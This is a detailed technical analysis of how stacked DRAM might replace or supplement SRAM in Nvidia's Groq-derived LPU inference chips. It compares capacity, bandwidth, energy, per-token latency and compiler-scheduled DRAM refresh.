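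SK hynix engineer Choi Kang-sik said in November 2026 that the company's 3D DRAM would need about 75 layers to match the density of its current flat technology, 1c DRAM. HardverFokusz.hu's *2031-ben indulhat az SK hynix 3D DRAM gyártása* (2026) reports that the first product is meant to have 100 layers and that mass production could begin in 2031. If density grows in proportion to the number of layers, that product would be only about a third denser than 1c. Flat DRAM will probably improve by 2031, so much of the benefit would have to come from later versions with 200 or 300 layers.

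SK hynix said in its October earnings call that it would keep its present flat cell structure for now, while preparing both a smaller flat cell and DRAM with vertically stacked cells, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "D램 4F² 기술, 구현과 상용화 달라"*. The company also said that making a new cell work is different from having a product ready to sell, which requires acceptable yield, reliability and cost. Monolithic 3D DRAM is therefore almost certainly too late for the LP40, which Nvidia plans for 2028.

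The term also doesn't specify where the chip would go. A maker could sell monolithic dies on ordinary modules, put them into HBM stacks or bond them to a processor.

| | 3DS | HBM | DRAM-on-logic | Monolithic 3D DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is stacked | DRAM dies on one another | DRAM dies on a base die | DRAM dies on or under the processor | Layers of cells inside one DRAM die |
| Connections in the stack | TSVs, usually with solder bumps | TSVs, usually with solder bumps | Usually hybrid bonding, plus TSVs when there are several DRAM dies | Wiring built together with the cells |
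| Position | On a module, centimetres from the processor | Beside the processor, on an interposer | Directly above or below the processor | Depends on the product |
| Interface to the processor | Ordinary DDR4 or DDR5 | Very wide, 2,048 data connections in HBM4 | Custom, spread over the face of the chip | Depends on the product |
| Main strength | Capacity | Bandwidth, with good capacity | Bandwidth | Bits per chip |
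| On sale in late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Early products; SK hynix's version is in development | No, expected around 2031 |

### Designs near the borders

Custom HBM is easy to confuse with DRAM-on-logic because it puts the customer's own logic underneath the DRAM. With ordinary HBM, the memory controller is on the processor. In August 2026, Nvidia announced NVHBM, which moves the controller into the base die of the stack. According to Nvidia's technical description, this allows a narrower connection to the processor and shrinks the processor's interface circuits by up to 67% compared with the standard for HBM4E, the next version of HBM. Nvidia also promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack.

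NVHBM is still HBM because the main processor is beside the stack and all data crosses the interposer. Only the interface differs from the JEDEC standard, so that standard can't be the test for what counts as HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* describes a similar approach by the chip designer Marvell, which uses its own interface for custom HBM and places the stacks next to the processor. SK hynix also treats custom HBM and 3D stacked DRAM as different products. Myung listed them separately in his October talk.

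heise gives a different account of custom HBM, in which control logic moves out of the base die and into the processor. That was in March, before Nvidia had explained its design, so Nvidia's later description is the better guide. Nvidia says it will use the same technology in its own future GPUs. For other companies' chips, the only customer it has named is Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which hadn't specified the chip that would use it, according to Amir (2026), in *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

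The distinction between HBM and DRAM-on-logic is less clear if the base die does some of the computing. TweakTown's *The next-gen HBM chips will combine both GPU and HBM* cites a Korean report that Nvidia and Meta were talking to memory makers about putting GPU cores in the base die. The DRAM would be directly above those cores, so the stack would be DRAM-on-logic for them but still HBM for the main GPU next to it.

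But being under the DRAM wouldn't automatically give those cores more bandwidth. Ma and Patterson point out that if a designer adds computing to the base die of an existing HBM design and leaves the memory interface unchanged, the bandwidth stays the same. The chip does use less power, because the data travels a shorter distance. To get more bandwidth as well, the designer needs a wider and denser interface between the DRAM and the logic, which they treat as a separate approach called custom 3D.

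A stack of DRAM joined by TSVs and placed on the processor is also DRAM-on-logic, even if it uses solder instead of hybrid bonding. JEDEC published a standard for one such memory, Wide I/O, years ago. JEDEC's *3D-ICs* describes it as a mobile DRAM with TSVs that sits on top of a phone's main processor. The first version had 512 data connections at 200 megabits per second each, for a total of 12.8 GB/s, a quarter of what one DDR5-6400 module delivers today. It saved power and space, but placing it on the processor didn't make it fast by present standards.

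One design can also belong to two categories. Li and colleagues mention Stratum, a proposed accelerator for mixture-of-experts models that would bond monolithic 3D DRAM to a logic die. It would count as monolithic because of how its memory cells are built, and also as DRAM-on-logic because of where the memory sits.

Bonding can also be used to make the DRAM chip itself. SK hynix might make the memory cells of its future 3D DRAM in one process and the circuits that control them in another, according to *SK Hynix pushes deeper into logic for next-generation 3D DRAM* (Wang, 2026). If it then joined the two, the result would literally be DRAM bonded to logic. But that logic would only operate the memory and wouldn't run a language model, so the product would still be a memory chip.

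### What "3DS" could mean in the Groq report

전's definition of 3DS fits the JEDEC product. Taken literally, it means the next LPU would use ordinary server memory in a taller package.

The table compares the bandwidth this would give each LPU with the 150 TB/s of the LP30's SRAM. A large server processor has twelve channels, with one module per channel.

| Memory for one LPU | Bandwidth | How many times faster the LP30's SRAM is |
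|---|---|---|
| DDR5 behind an FPGA, as in today's LPX rack | 12.5 GB/s | 12,000 |
| One channel of DDR5-6400 | 51 GB/s | 2,900 |
| Twelve channels of DDR5-6400 | 614 GB/s | 240 |
| Eight HBM4 stacks | 16 TB/s | 9 |

Stacking more dies in each 3DS package wouldn't change these figures. Twelve channels per LPU is also a very generous assumption, because a rack of 256 LPUs would need 3,072 memory modules. Even then, the rack could read 157 TB/s from its DRAM, about a tenth of what the 72 Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack get from their HBM. With one channel per LPU, it would read 13 TB/s, less than a single Rubin GPU reads from its HBM. An LPU that kept its weights in 3DS would decode more slowly than the GPUs it is meant to speed up.

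The LPU also doesn't need the extra module capacity that 3DS is designed to provide. To fit a trillion eight-bit weights into one rack, each LPU needs 3.9 GB, and a single 64 GB module holds 16 times as much without any stacking.

3DS could still be useful as a second, slower store beside the SRAM, holding data that the LPUs need only occasionally, as the DDR5 in today's LPX rack does. One DDR5-6400 channel connected directly to each LPU would be four times as fast as the present route through the FPGA. There is some precedent, since Ma and Patterson note that both Groq and Cerebras had to add external DRAM to designs that originally relied on SRAM. The timing also favours this reading, because Nvidia could buy 3DS memory today, while SK hynix hasn't finished developing DRAM that goes on a processor.

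But this reading conflicts with most of the rest of 전's article. 전 writes that the new chip will use DRAM instead of SRAM, and a slower store beside the SRAM wouldn't replace it. He also describes the plan as 3D packaging, which stacks several dies so that they work like one chip. Memory modules on a circuit board don't match that description. Nvidia could add modules with 3DS packages to the existing rack, subject to the limits of its FPGAs, and would hardly need a new generation of LPU to do so.

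A simpler explanation is that the similar names caused a mix-up. JEDEC's document for 3DS is titled "3D Stacked DRAM". SK hynix uses the same three words in English for DRAM placed on a GPU or NPU, and Ahn had presented that product at the trade fair six days before 전's article appeared. A reporter who shortened SK hynix's name to "3DS" and looked that up would find the JEDEC product, with its ordinary interface and emphasis on capacity. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would explain how a correct definition ended up in an article about a different technology.

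Korean coverage of SK hynix had already mixed up such terms. On 8 September, two of the company's vice presidents spoke at a company forum about wide data buses, very short connections and the difficulty of bonding chips, which are concerns of DRAM-on-logic. The ZDNet Korea article *SK하이닉스 "3D D램에 파운드리 공정 활용"* (진, 2026) called the subject "3D DRAM" and defined it as DRAM with vertically stacked cells, which is the monolithic kind. *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "메모리 시장 '곡선도로'…고객 시선서 기회 찾아야"* (권, 2026) covered the same forum and used "3D memory" for both vertically built devices and joined chips with different functions.

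ZDNet Korea later changed the article's headline from "3D DRAM" to "3D stacked DRAM". 전's report on Groq lists the article under its new headline as a related story. This connects the Groq plan with SK hynix's stacked memory rather than with server modules, but it is weak evidence because software may have compiled the list.

Nvidia could in theory place a true 3DS stack on top of the LPU, which would fit both the definition and the talk of 3D packaging. But it would then take on the heat and manufacturing problems of stacking memory on a processor without getting the high bandwidth that is the main reason to do it. An ordinary DDR5 chip has at most 16 data pins, which deliver 12.8 GB/s at DDR5-6400 speed, and every die in the stack shares them. A dozen such stacks on one LPU would deliver 154 GB/s, about a thousandth of the SRAM's bandwidth.

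DRAM-on-logic is therefore the much more likely meaning. It matches the replacement of SRAM, the 3D packaging and SemiAnalysis's earlier account of DRAM joined to the LP40 by hybrid bonding. But it would mean that 전 or his source was wrong about the interface, the most specific technical detail in the article. If that detail is right, the LPU will need SRAM for everything it reads at full speed, and a large model will need about as many chips as before.

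## What stacked DRAM would change in capacity, speed and power

Nvidia has published no figures for an LPU with DRAM bonded to it, but we can make a rough estimate from similar chips that several research groups have built or modelled for language models. The LP30 is close to the maximum size for a single chip, and most of the research designs use processors of about 800 mm², so a reasonable test case is an LPU of that size with one to four layers of DRAM on top.

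### Capacity

The capacity of such a stack is its area times the density of the DRAM times the number of layers. Li and colleagues checked their simulator, ATLAS, against a real test chip, which provides a density for the calculation. The chip has four DRAM dies of 800 mm², each with 8,192 banks of 2.5 MB. That is 20 GB per die, or about 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre. The table applies this density to the LPU and leaves out its SRAM in the two DRAM columns.

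| | LP30 | One DRAM layer | Four DRAM layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 0.5 GB | 20 GB | 80 GB |
| Chips for a trillion weights at 8 bits | 2,000 | 50 | 13 |
| Chips for Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 2,800 | 70 | 18 |
| Memory in a rack of 256 chips | 128 GB | 5.1 TB | 20.5 TB |

One layer of DRAM would give each chip 40 times the LP30's memory, more than enough to fit today's largest open models into a single rack. With four layers, a rack of LPUs would hold about as much as the 72 Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack, which have 20.7 TB of HBM in total.

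The extra capacity would matter most for the KV cache. An LPX rack that holds Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight has room left for the cache of one 128,000-token conversation. With one DRAM layer per chip, it would have room for 117. Nvidia could then keep the cache on the LPUs for large models too, instead of on the GPUs.

Other designs assume similar densities. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses 20 GB per die for a design called Helios, but this isn't an independent check because the two papers share a lead author and industrial partners. *DeepStack* assumes about 17 GB per layer for the same area. SK hynix's DRAM may be denser than either.

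### Bandwidth

The stacked memory would be much slower than the SRAM. The ATLAS test chip has 262,144 data connections between its DRAM and its processor, 16 times as many as a GPU with eight HBM4 stacks. But each connection carries only 0.5 gigabits a second, a sixteenth of the standard HBM4 rate, so both memories have a total bandwidth of about 16 TB/s. A Rubin GPU gets 22 TB/s from faster HBM4 stacks.

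| Chip | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP30, SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 300,000 |
| ATLAS test chip, four DRAM layers | 80 GB | 16 TB/s | 200 |
| *DeepStack*, four DRAM layers | 69 GB | 13 TB/s | 190 |
| Davies and colleagues, stacked DRAM | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 830 |
| Davies and colleagues, HBM4 | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | 94 |

The last two rows are hypothetical chips of 800 mm² that Davies and colleagues used in their modelling study.

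Every DRAM die in the test chip has its own data connections, so a single layer would deliver only about 4 TB/s. Adding layers increases bandwidth and capacity in the same proportion, so reading the whole memory takes about 5 milliseconds regardless of the number of layers. If a dense model, which uses all its weights for each token, filled the memory, a single user could get at most 200 tokens a second. Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for each token, so its limit would be about 5,400 tokens a second if the experts it selects are spread evenly across the memory.

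In March, Patel and colleagues expected the LP40 to have only slightly less bandwidth than it would with SRAM, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The fastest stacked DRAM in the table has a fifth of the LP30's bandwidth, and it exists only in a model. SK hynix's target implies at least 330,000 data connections. With that minimum, each connection would have to carry about 3.6 gigabits a second to reach 150 TB/s, seven times the rate in the test chip.

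Faster memory also needs more memory controllers, which take space from the arithmetic units, and it produces more heat. When Li and colleagues doubled the bandwidth to 32 TB/s in their simulator, they had to give up 30% of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise have fitted on the chip to keep it just below 85 °C. At 64 TB/s, the chip overheated even at a tenth of its normal clock speed. An LPU does less arithmetic than a GPU and might have better cooling, so it could perhaps reach a somewhat higher bandwidth. Still, memory "slightly slower than SRAM" would require much better DRAM than any of these studies describe.

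Software also can't always reach the full bandwidth. DRAM works best when the chip reads whole rows from many banks at once. In the ATLAS simulations, changing the row length changed the share of peak bandwidth that matrix multiplication reached by up to 60.7 percentage points. Splitting a model over many chips makes the problem worse, because each chip reads smaller pieces. The eight experts that DeepSeek-V3 picks in a layer have about 350 million weights. If these are spread over 256 chips at one byte per weight, each chip reads 1.4 MB, which takes less than 0.1 microseconds to transfer at 16 TB/s, and waiting for the first data to arrive can take just as long.

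### Time per token

Slower memory doesn't slow the whole system by the same factor, because chips also spend time exchanging results. A lower bound for the time per token is

$$t \ge \frac{W}{pB} + ns$$

where $W$ is the number of bytes the chips read for one token, $B$ the bandwidth of one chip, $p$ the number of chips reading at the same time, $n$ the number of exchanges per token and $s$ the time each exchange takes. This is the model by Davies and colleagues without the time for arithmetic, which is almost never the limit with few users.

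The simplest case has only one chip reading at a time and ignores the exchanges. For a 31-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, such as Gemma 4 31B, the formula gives:

| Memory | Bandwidth | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP30's SRAM | 150 TB/s | 0.21 ms | 4,800 |
| Stacked DRAM, as modelled | 30 TB/s | 1.0 ms | 970 |
| HBM4, as modelled | 18 TB/s | 1.7 ms | 580 |
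| Stacked DRAM, as in the test chip | 16 TB/s | 1.9 ms | 520 |

The SRAM system is nine times as fast as the test chip's DRAM, but it needs 62 chips that run one after another. One chip with four DRAM layers could hold the whole model and wouldn't have to exchange data with other chips.

If all 62 chips read at once, the type of memory matters much less. Reading the weights from DRAM at 16 TB/s takes 31 microseconds instead of 3. Tom's Hardware reported that the LPX rack produced 3,431 tokens a second in the Hot Chips test. Adding 28 microseconds per token would lower that to about 3,130, a loss of 9%. This assumes that Nvidia spread the model evenly over the chips and that everything else took the same time.

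An operator would rather use the extra capacity to run the model on fewer chips. That makes each exchange quicker, but leaves fewer chips to read the weights. Moving from SRAM to DRAM makes a single user's tokens faster only if

$$n(s_{\text{SRAM}} - s_{\text{DRAM}}) > \frac{W}{p_{\text{DRAM}}B_{\text{DRAM}}} - \frac{W}{p_{\text{SRAM}}B_{\text{SRAM}}}$$

In words, the time saved on exchanges has to exceed the extra time spent reading.

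Llama 3 70B is a close case. At one byte per weight, it needs 140 LP30s, while 15 chips with DRAM could hold it many times over and would fit in one tray. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, or 240 per token. For their hypothetical systems, they assume each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds with fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 with more. On the LPX rack's links, an exchange takes at least 0.35 microseconds within a tray and 0.7 across the rack. The table gives the resulting limits in tokens per second for one user.

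| System | With LPX link times | With the times in Davies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 140 chips, SRAM | 5,800 | 2,800 |
| 140 chips, DRAM at 16 TB/s | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 15 chips, DRAM at 16 TB/s | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 15 chips, HBM4 at 18 TB/s | 2,900 | 3,300 |
| 15 chips, DRAM at 30 TB/s | 4,200 | 4,900 |

In both columns, the 15 chips with 16 TB/s spend 288 microseconds more on reading than the 140 SRAM chips. With the LPX link times, they save only 84 microseconds on exchanges, so they are half as fast overall. With the other set of times, they save 312 microseconds and are slightly faster overall. With the LPX links, each of the 15 chips would need about 54 TB/s to match the SRAM system.

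The LPX column is probably too optimistic about communication. The formula allows 171 microseconds for Llama 3 70B on 140 chips, but the real rack took 290 microseconds per token with a model less than half that size. If much of the difference comes from exchanges between chips that a smaller group would finish sooner, DRAM would do better than the column suggests. But some of it may be overhead that doesn't depend on the number of chips.

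The SRAM system's advantage also shrinks when exchanges between chips are slow. With Llama 3.1 405B and 128 chips working on each layer, the formula gives about 1,700 tokens a second for SRAM at the 117 TB/s that Davies and colleagues assume, and 1,500 for stacked DRAM at 30 TB/s. Almost four times the bandwidth makes the system only 13% faster, because the exchanges take 567 microseconds per token either way. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds instead of 1.5, the figures would be 9,700 and 5,500 tokens a second. Groq's fast, tightly scheduled links are therefore a reason to keep fast memory.

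The case for DRAM is strongest for very large models. With SRAM alone, a trillion eight-bit weights need eight racks, and the GPUs have to coordinate them with a round trip in every model layer. Thirteen LPUs with four DRAM layers each would hold the same model in one tray. If the model used 5% of its weights per token and had 80 layers, reading the weights would take 240 microseconds and the exchanges at least 84, for a total of at least 324. The SRAM system would take about as long if each of its 80 round trips took 4 microseconds, which is easily possible over Ethernet through an FPGA and a switch. So even DRAM at 16 TB/s might not make these models slower for a single user, and it would cut the number of LPUs by a factor of 150.

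This estimate assumes that each chip reads an equal share of the chosen experts. Helios splits each expert across all the cores of a chip but puts different experts on different chips, so a chip holding three of a token's experts would take three times as long as a chip holding one, and the other chips would have to wait for it.

Slower memory would also change how the LPU serves many users at once. With DRAM at 16 TB/s, the chip would have to use each weight it reads for about 38 tokens, instead of about four, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Up to that point, adding users would slow responses only slightly, apart from the time needed to read their caches, which the chip would have room to store. The LPU would become more like a GPU, with a lower top speed but higher total output per chip.

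### Results for similar designs

The research papers mostly find that DRAM bonded to the processor makes decode two to three times as fast as on a GPU. Li and colleagues used ATLAS to simulate eight chips like their test chip and compared them with eight H200s, Nvidia GPUs with 4.8 TB/s of HBM each. They ran four models, including Llama 3 70B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B, with 16 or 64 users. Their design was 2.53 times as fast on average and 6.66 times as energy-efficient. Its memory bandwidth was 3.3 times as high, so speed rose less than bandwidth, as expected from the formula when communication takes part of the time.

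In simulations of Helios with eight chips, communication between the chips took 28% of the decode time on average, ranging from 9% to 53% depending on the model and the workload. Communication between cores on the same chip took another 7%. Helios was 3.25 times as fast on average as the best competing design, but the competing designs were all built around the A100, a GPU from 2020.

*DeepStack* compares stacked DRAM with HBM in systems with the same total processor area, equal to 32 chips of 800 mm². With a single user, decode was up to 2.79 times as fast with stacked DRAM. With 1,024 users at once, it was only 1.30 to 1.48 times as fast, because the chips could reuse each weight for many tokens. Prefill speed hardly differed. The single-user result matters more for an LPU, which is designed to serve a few users quickly.

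None of these three comparisons includes a GPU with HBM4. *DeepStack* and the ATLAS study use the H200 as their strongest competitor, and a Rubin GPU has more than four times the H200's bandwidth. Most of the reported speed advantage would disappear against Rubin if the stacked DRAM stayed at 13 to 16 TB/s. Davies and colleagues do include HBM4, and their hypothetical stacked DRAM is faster only because they assume it reaches 30 TB/s.

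Real systems would also be slower than the formula suggests. Davies and colleagues' model gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens a second as a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. The ATLAS simulator is more reliable, with results for whole models within 6.4% of the test chip's. But that accuracy applies to a particular chip with ordinary cores, not to an LPU with a fixed schedule.

### Energy

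Stacking DRAM on the processor saves energy mainly because the data travels a much shorter distance. At the Semicon Taiwan trade fair in September 2026, SK hynix vice president Kim Ho-sik said that moving a bit takes 2 to 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) when the memory is beside the processor, as 권 reported. With DRAM directly on top of the processor, it would take 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules. At the LP30's 150 TB/s, moving the data would use 2,400 to 3,600 watts with memory beside the processor and 240 to 360 watts with DRAM on top. HBM, which sits beside the processor, would therefore use too much power at that speed for a single chip, but stacked DRAM might be feasible.

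But these figures cover only moving the data. Reading it from the DRAM cells also takes energy, which stacking doesn't eliminate. Li and colleagues give 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for a complete access to stacked DRAM. They say this is 77% to 83% less than for HBM, which implies almost 4 picojoules per bit for HBM. Ma and Patterson list 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 GB/s, or about 3 picojoules per bit. The saving is therefore closer to a factor of four or five than to the factor of ten in SK hynix's figures.

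| | 16 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 3 to 4 pJ per bit | 380 to 510 W | 3,600 to 4,800 W |
| Stacked DRAM, 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit | 84 to 113 W | 790 to 1,060 W |

A stack running at 16 TB/s would be easy to power. At 150 TB/s, the DRAM alone could use about a kilowatt, all of it in or next to dies that have to stay cool. This is another reason to expect stacked DRAM to provide much less bandwidth than SRAM.

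Stacked DRAM uses more energy per bit than SRAM. The Helios design assumes 0.019 picojoules per bit for its SRAM, about a thirty-fifth of what it assumes for its DRAM. That SRAM figure somewhat understates the energy SRAM would use in an LPU, because it covers small buffers next to the arithmetic units, while an LPU also has to move data across the chip.

The number of chips affects a system's total energy use more than the energy of each memory read does. Reading Llama 3 70B's weights once, at one byte each, takes about 0.4 joules from stacked DRAM and 0.01 from SRAM. Davies and colleagues assume 1 watt per square millimetre, or 800 watts for a large chip. At that power, 140 SRAM chips producing 2,800 tokens a second for one user would use 40 joules per token. Fifteen chips with DRAM, producing 2,900 tokens a second, would use less than 5, including the memory. LPUs may well use less than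 800 watts, but the ratio would stay about the same if both kinds of chip used less. Energy per token would fall for both systems if more users shared the machine.

In the modelling study, SRAM also loses its efficiency when users accept slower output. For Llama 3 70B with short conversations, DRAM systems were nearly ten times more cost-effective than SRAM-only systems at low speeds per user. Nvidia can avoid some of this inefficiency by sending requests that can accept slower output to its GPUs, but an LPU with DRAM could also serve some of them.

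A design that puts capacity first could save more energy by leaving some DRAM layers without data connections of their own. These layers add capacity but no bandwidth. In *DeepStack*, which models such layers, the most energy-efficient designs had more layers in total but fewer connected ones than the fastest designs, and produced 3% to 24% more tokens per joule. Such a design might suit Nvidia if it mainly wants room for rarely used experts, but each unconnected layer would lower the memory's bandwidth relative to its capacity.

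### SRAM as a first level

An LPU with stacked DRAM would still need SRAM. The processor can't work directly on data in the DRAM, so it needs somewhere to put data that has arrived and that it hasn't used yet. The minimum size follows from Little's law, a general rule about queues:

$$\text{buffer size} \ge \text{bandwidth} \times \text{latency}$$

At a latency of 100 nanoseconds, the buffer must hold at least 1.6 MB at 16 TB/s, or 15 MB at 150 TB/s. With a smaller buffer, the chip has to stop requesting data before the first data arrives, and part of the bandwidth goes unused. In *DeepStack*'s simulations, this limited how many layers were useful. Usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers, and a 12-layer stack delivered 39.6% less despite its higher theoretical bandwidth.

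Practical designs have more SRAM than this minimum because they also use it to store intermediate results and reuse weights for several users. The ATLAS chip has 64 MB and Helios has 80 MB. Li and colleagues found that cutting ATLAS's SRAM from 4 MB to 1 MB per core made room for only 6% more arithmetic, because small SRAM blocks need more surrounding circuitry to deliver the same bandwidth. Increasing it much beyond 4 MB took too much space from the arithmetic units.

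The LP30's 500 MB is six to eight times what these designs use. Nvidia could shrink it to make room for memory controllers, which take up about 10% of each core in Helios. Or it could keep most of the SRAM and store there the data that the chips read for every token. SRAM is so much faster that reading from it takes almost no time by comparison, so the reading time becomes roughly

$$t_{\text{read}} \approx \frac{(1-f)W}{pB_{\text{DRAM}}}$$

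where $f$ is the share of the bytes read per token that comes from SRAM.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so SRAM that holds a small share of the weights can supply a much larger share of the reads. Eighteen LPUs with four DRAM layers each could hold Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights, and their SRAM could hold 9 GB, less than 1% of the model. Kimi K3 reads only about 52 GB per token, so if the SRAM were filled with weights that every token uses, such as those of the attention layers, it would supply 17% of the reads. Seventy LPUs with one layer each would have 35 GB of SRAM, which could supply up to two thirds of the reads if every token uses the same 35 GB of weights. In this respect, more chips with shallower stacks would be better.

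The two levels of memory would also suit speculative decoding. A rack of 256 such LPUs could keep a 30 GB draft model in its 128 GB of SRAM and the large model in DRAM. The large model would check several of the draft model's guesses per pass, which would make up for part of the DRAM's lower bandwidth, and the guesses wouldn't have to travel between LPUs and GPUs.

Because the LPU has no hardware caches, its compiler would have to assign each piece of data to SRAM or stacked DRAM and schedule any copying between them.

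## Whether a chip with fixed timing can use DRAM

The LPU's compiler can schedule copies from DRAM to SRAM only if it knows when the data will arrive. Unlike SRAM reads, DRAM reads don't always take the same time. With fixed timing, a weight that arrived even one cycle late would put the wrong number into a calculation.

A DRAM chip carries out each command in a set number of cycles. Most of the uncertainty in DRAM timing comes from the memory controller, which chooses the order and timing of commands while the program runs. According to xpu.pub, Groq's compiler needs complete control of the processor's state. An ordinary DRAM controller would take away part of that control because it keeps rows open, reorders requests and starts refreshes on its own. An LPU could use DRAM if the compiler made those decisions or if the chip could hide their effects.

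### Why DRAM reads take different times

The table gives rounded times typical of DDR4 memory. The cycle counts use two clock speeds for the first LPU, the 1 GHz that Abts and colleagues assumed and the 900 MHz that Electronics For You lists. The refresh time comes from *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022). The LP30's clock and the timings of a custom stacked DRAM may well differ.

| Event | Time | Cycles at 1 GHz | Cycles at 900 MHz |
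|---|---|---|---|
| Read from a row that is already open | 14 ns | 14 | 13 |
| Open a row, then read | 28 ns | 28 | 26 |
| Close one row, open another, then read | 42 ns | 42 | 38 |
| Shortest time between opening two rows in one bank | 46 ns | 46 | 42 |
| Refresh | 410 ns | 410 | 369 |

The first three lines show that the same read can take three times as long depending on which row an earlier request left open.

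Requests for different rows of the same bank also have to queue. If each takes 46 cycles, the tenth waits over 400 cycles before its row can open, while requests to ten different banks could largely overlap. Groq used this kind of competition as an argument against GPUs. In its example, 2,560 threads (separate sequences of instructions) compete for 16 memory channels, and the controller reorders their requests, so the delay for each request is unpredictable.

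Refresh causes the longest pauses. Microchip's manual page *Refresh* explains that its memory controller never interrupts a read in progress but delays the next request if a refresh is due. A read can therefore be delayed by up to about 410 cycles. Denser chips pause for longer. GlobalSino lists pauses of 110 nanoseconds for a 1-gigabit chip and 890 nanoseconds for a 32-gigabit chip, once every 7.8 microseconds. Refresh therefore takes up 1.4% of the time on the smaller chip and 11% on the larger one.

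Refresh delays cause a moderate loss of performance in ordinary computers. Nair, Chou and Qureshi (2014), in *Refresh Pausing in DRAM Memory Systems*, calculated that removing the delays would improve performance by 7.2% on average. The loss would be greater for a large group of LPUs that refreshed independently. If each of 256 chips stopped for 410 nanoseconds every 7.8 microseconds, at least one would be refreshing at almost any moment. Whenever all the chips had to finish one step before starting the next, they would usually be waiting for one that had just paused.

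Hot DRAM needs refreshing twice as often, so refreshes could pause the same program more often on a hot chip than on a cool one. *Self-Managing DRAM* cites temperatures of up to 97 °C in HBM.

Error correction is easier to schedule. If every read passes through the correction circuit, whether or not it contains an error, correction always takes the same time. If an error is too large to correct, the chip must read the data again or recompute the result, and the compiler can't predict when that will happen. If such errors are rare enough, the LPUs could all stop and compute the token again.

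### Reading ahead

The simplest remedy is to schedule every read as if it were the slowest possible. If the compiler keeps reads from queuing at any bank, the slowest read waits for a full refresh, opens a row and reads it, which takes about 440 cycles. The chip can request each weight at least that far in advance and hold it in SRAM until its scheduled cycle. The arithmetic units then read only from SRAM, where the timing is fixed.

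By Little's law, the buffer for this needs to hold only about 7 MB (16 TB/s times 440 nanoseconds), less than 2% of the LP30's SRAM. Even at 150 TB/s, it would need to hold only 66 MB.

This works because the chip uses the weights of a dense model in the same order for every token. For example, if Llama 3 70B runs on 15 LPUs at one byte per weight, each chip holds about 58 MB of weights per layer, which takes 3.6 microseconds to read at 16 TB/s. The SRAM could hold one layer's weights while the next layer's weights arrive, using 117 MB in total. A delay of 0.4 microseconds would then do no harm, as long as the DRAM keeps up on average.

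### Letting the compiler schedule refresh

The compiler can also decide when each part of the memory refreshes. In the following schedule, two banks share one set of data connections, the clock runs at 1 GHz, and each bank needs a 410-cycle refresh every 7,800 cycles.

| Cycles | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3,899 | Delivers weights | Refreshes for 410 cycles, then opens the first row it will need |
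| 3,900–7,799 | Refreshes for 410 cycles, then opens the first row it will need | Delivers weights |
| From 7,800 | Repeats from the start | Repeats from the start |

The compiler puts the first stretch of weights in bank A, the next in bank B, and so on. Refresh never delays a read, because it always happens in the bank that isn't delivering data. If the memory gets hot, the banks can swap roles every 1,950 cycles instead, which still leaves plenty of time for a refresh.

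Moving to a new row within bank A interrupts the data for at least 28 cycles, but the compiler can calculate when this will happen. A real memory would have several banks in each half, so one bank could open its next row while another delivered data.

If each bank has its own data connections, as it may in stacked DRAM, leaving half the banks idle wastes half the bandwidth. The compiler can instead divide the memory into 19 groups and refresh one at a time. Nineteen refreshes of 410 cycles take 7,790 cycles, which just fits into the interval. The other 18 groups stay available during each refresh, so refreshing uses up about 5% of the bandwidth, or about 10% at the faster rate for hot memory.

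Nair and colleagues found that scheduling refresh more carefully brought little benefit on its own in conventional systems. But a conventional controller must predict which requests will come next, whereas the LPU's compiler can determine most of them before the program starts. The design goal also differs, since predictable timing is useful to an LPU even if the average speed stays the same.

The DRAM's interface would have to let the compiler control when the memory refreshes. Microchip's controller issues refresh commands automatically, and *Self-Managing DRAM* proposes letting the memory chips manage their own maintenance. That would make it easier for manufacturers to introduce new maintenance methods, but it is the opposite of what an LPU needs. Nvidia would need a DRAM supplier to leave refresh timing to the processor, which is a reasonable request for custom memory.

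*Nonblocking DRAM Refresh* describes a way to avoid the pauses without such a schedule. The memory stores redundant data and refreshes only part of each block at a time. If a read needs data from the part being refreshed, the system calculates that data from the rest. This would make DRAM behave more like SRAM, but the redundant data would take up some of the capacity, which is the reason for using DRAM.

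### Predictable DRAM in real-time computing

Engineers who design control computers for cars and aircraft have a related problem. They must show that a task will meet its deadline even in the worst case, so memory that is fast only on average isn't good enough. *On the Off-chip Memory Latency of Real-Time Systems* (2018) divides the research into two approaches. Some researchers calculate the longest possible delay of an ordinary memory controller, but their estimates are very pessimistic because these controllers are designed to favor average speed over predictability. Others redesign the controller.

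PRET, a processor design from Reineke and others at Berkeley, takes the second approach. According to *Dynamic Priority Queue* (2012), its controller treats the memory's banks and ranks (sets of DRAM chips that respond together) as separate resources and alternates between them to hide their delays. A controller can make this fully regular by opening a row before each read and closing it afterwards, so that no read depends on the one before. With the DDR4 timings above, every read would take 28 cycles, and four banks in rotation could start a new read every 12 cycles.

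Pan and Mueller's *The Colored Refresh Server for DRAM* describes a design that handles refresh much like the two-bank schedule. It divides the memory into two groups and runs tasks that use one group while the other refreshes. A second design by Pan and Mueller moves refresh from rank to rank in a fixed rotation. It is for cyclic executives, which are programs that repeat the same schedule, so it is a closer match to an LPU.

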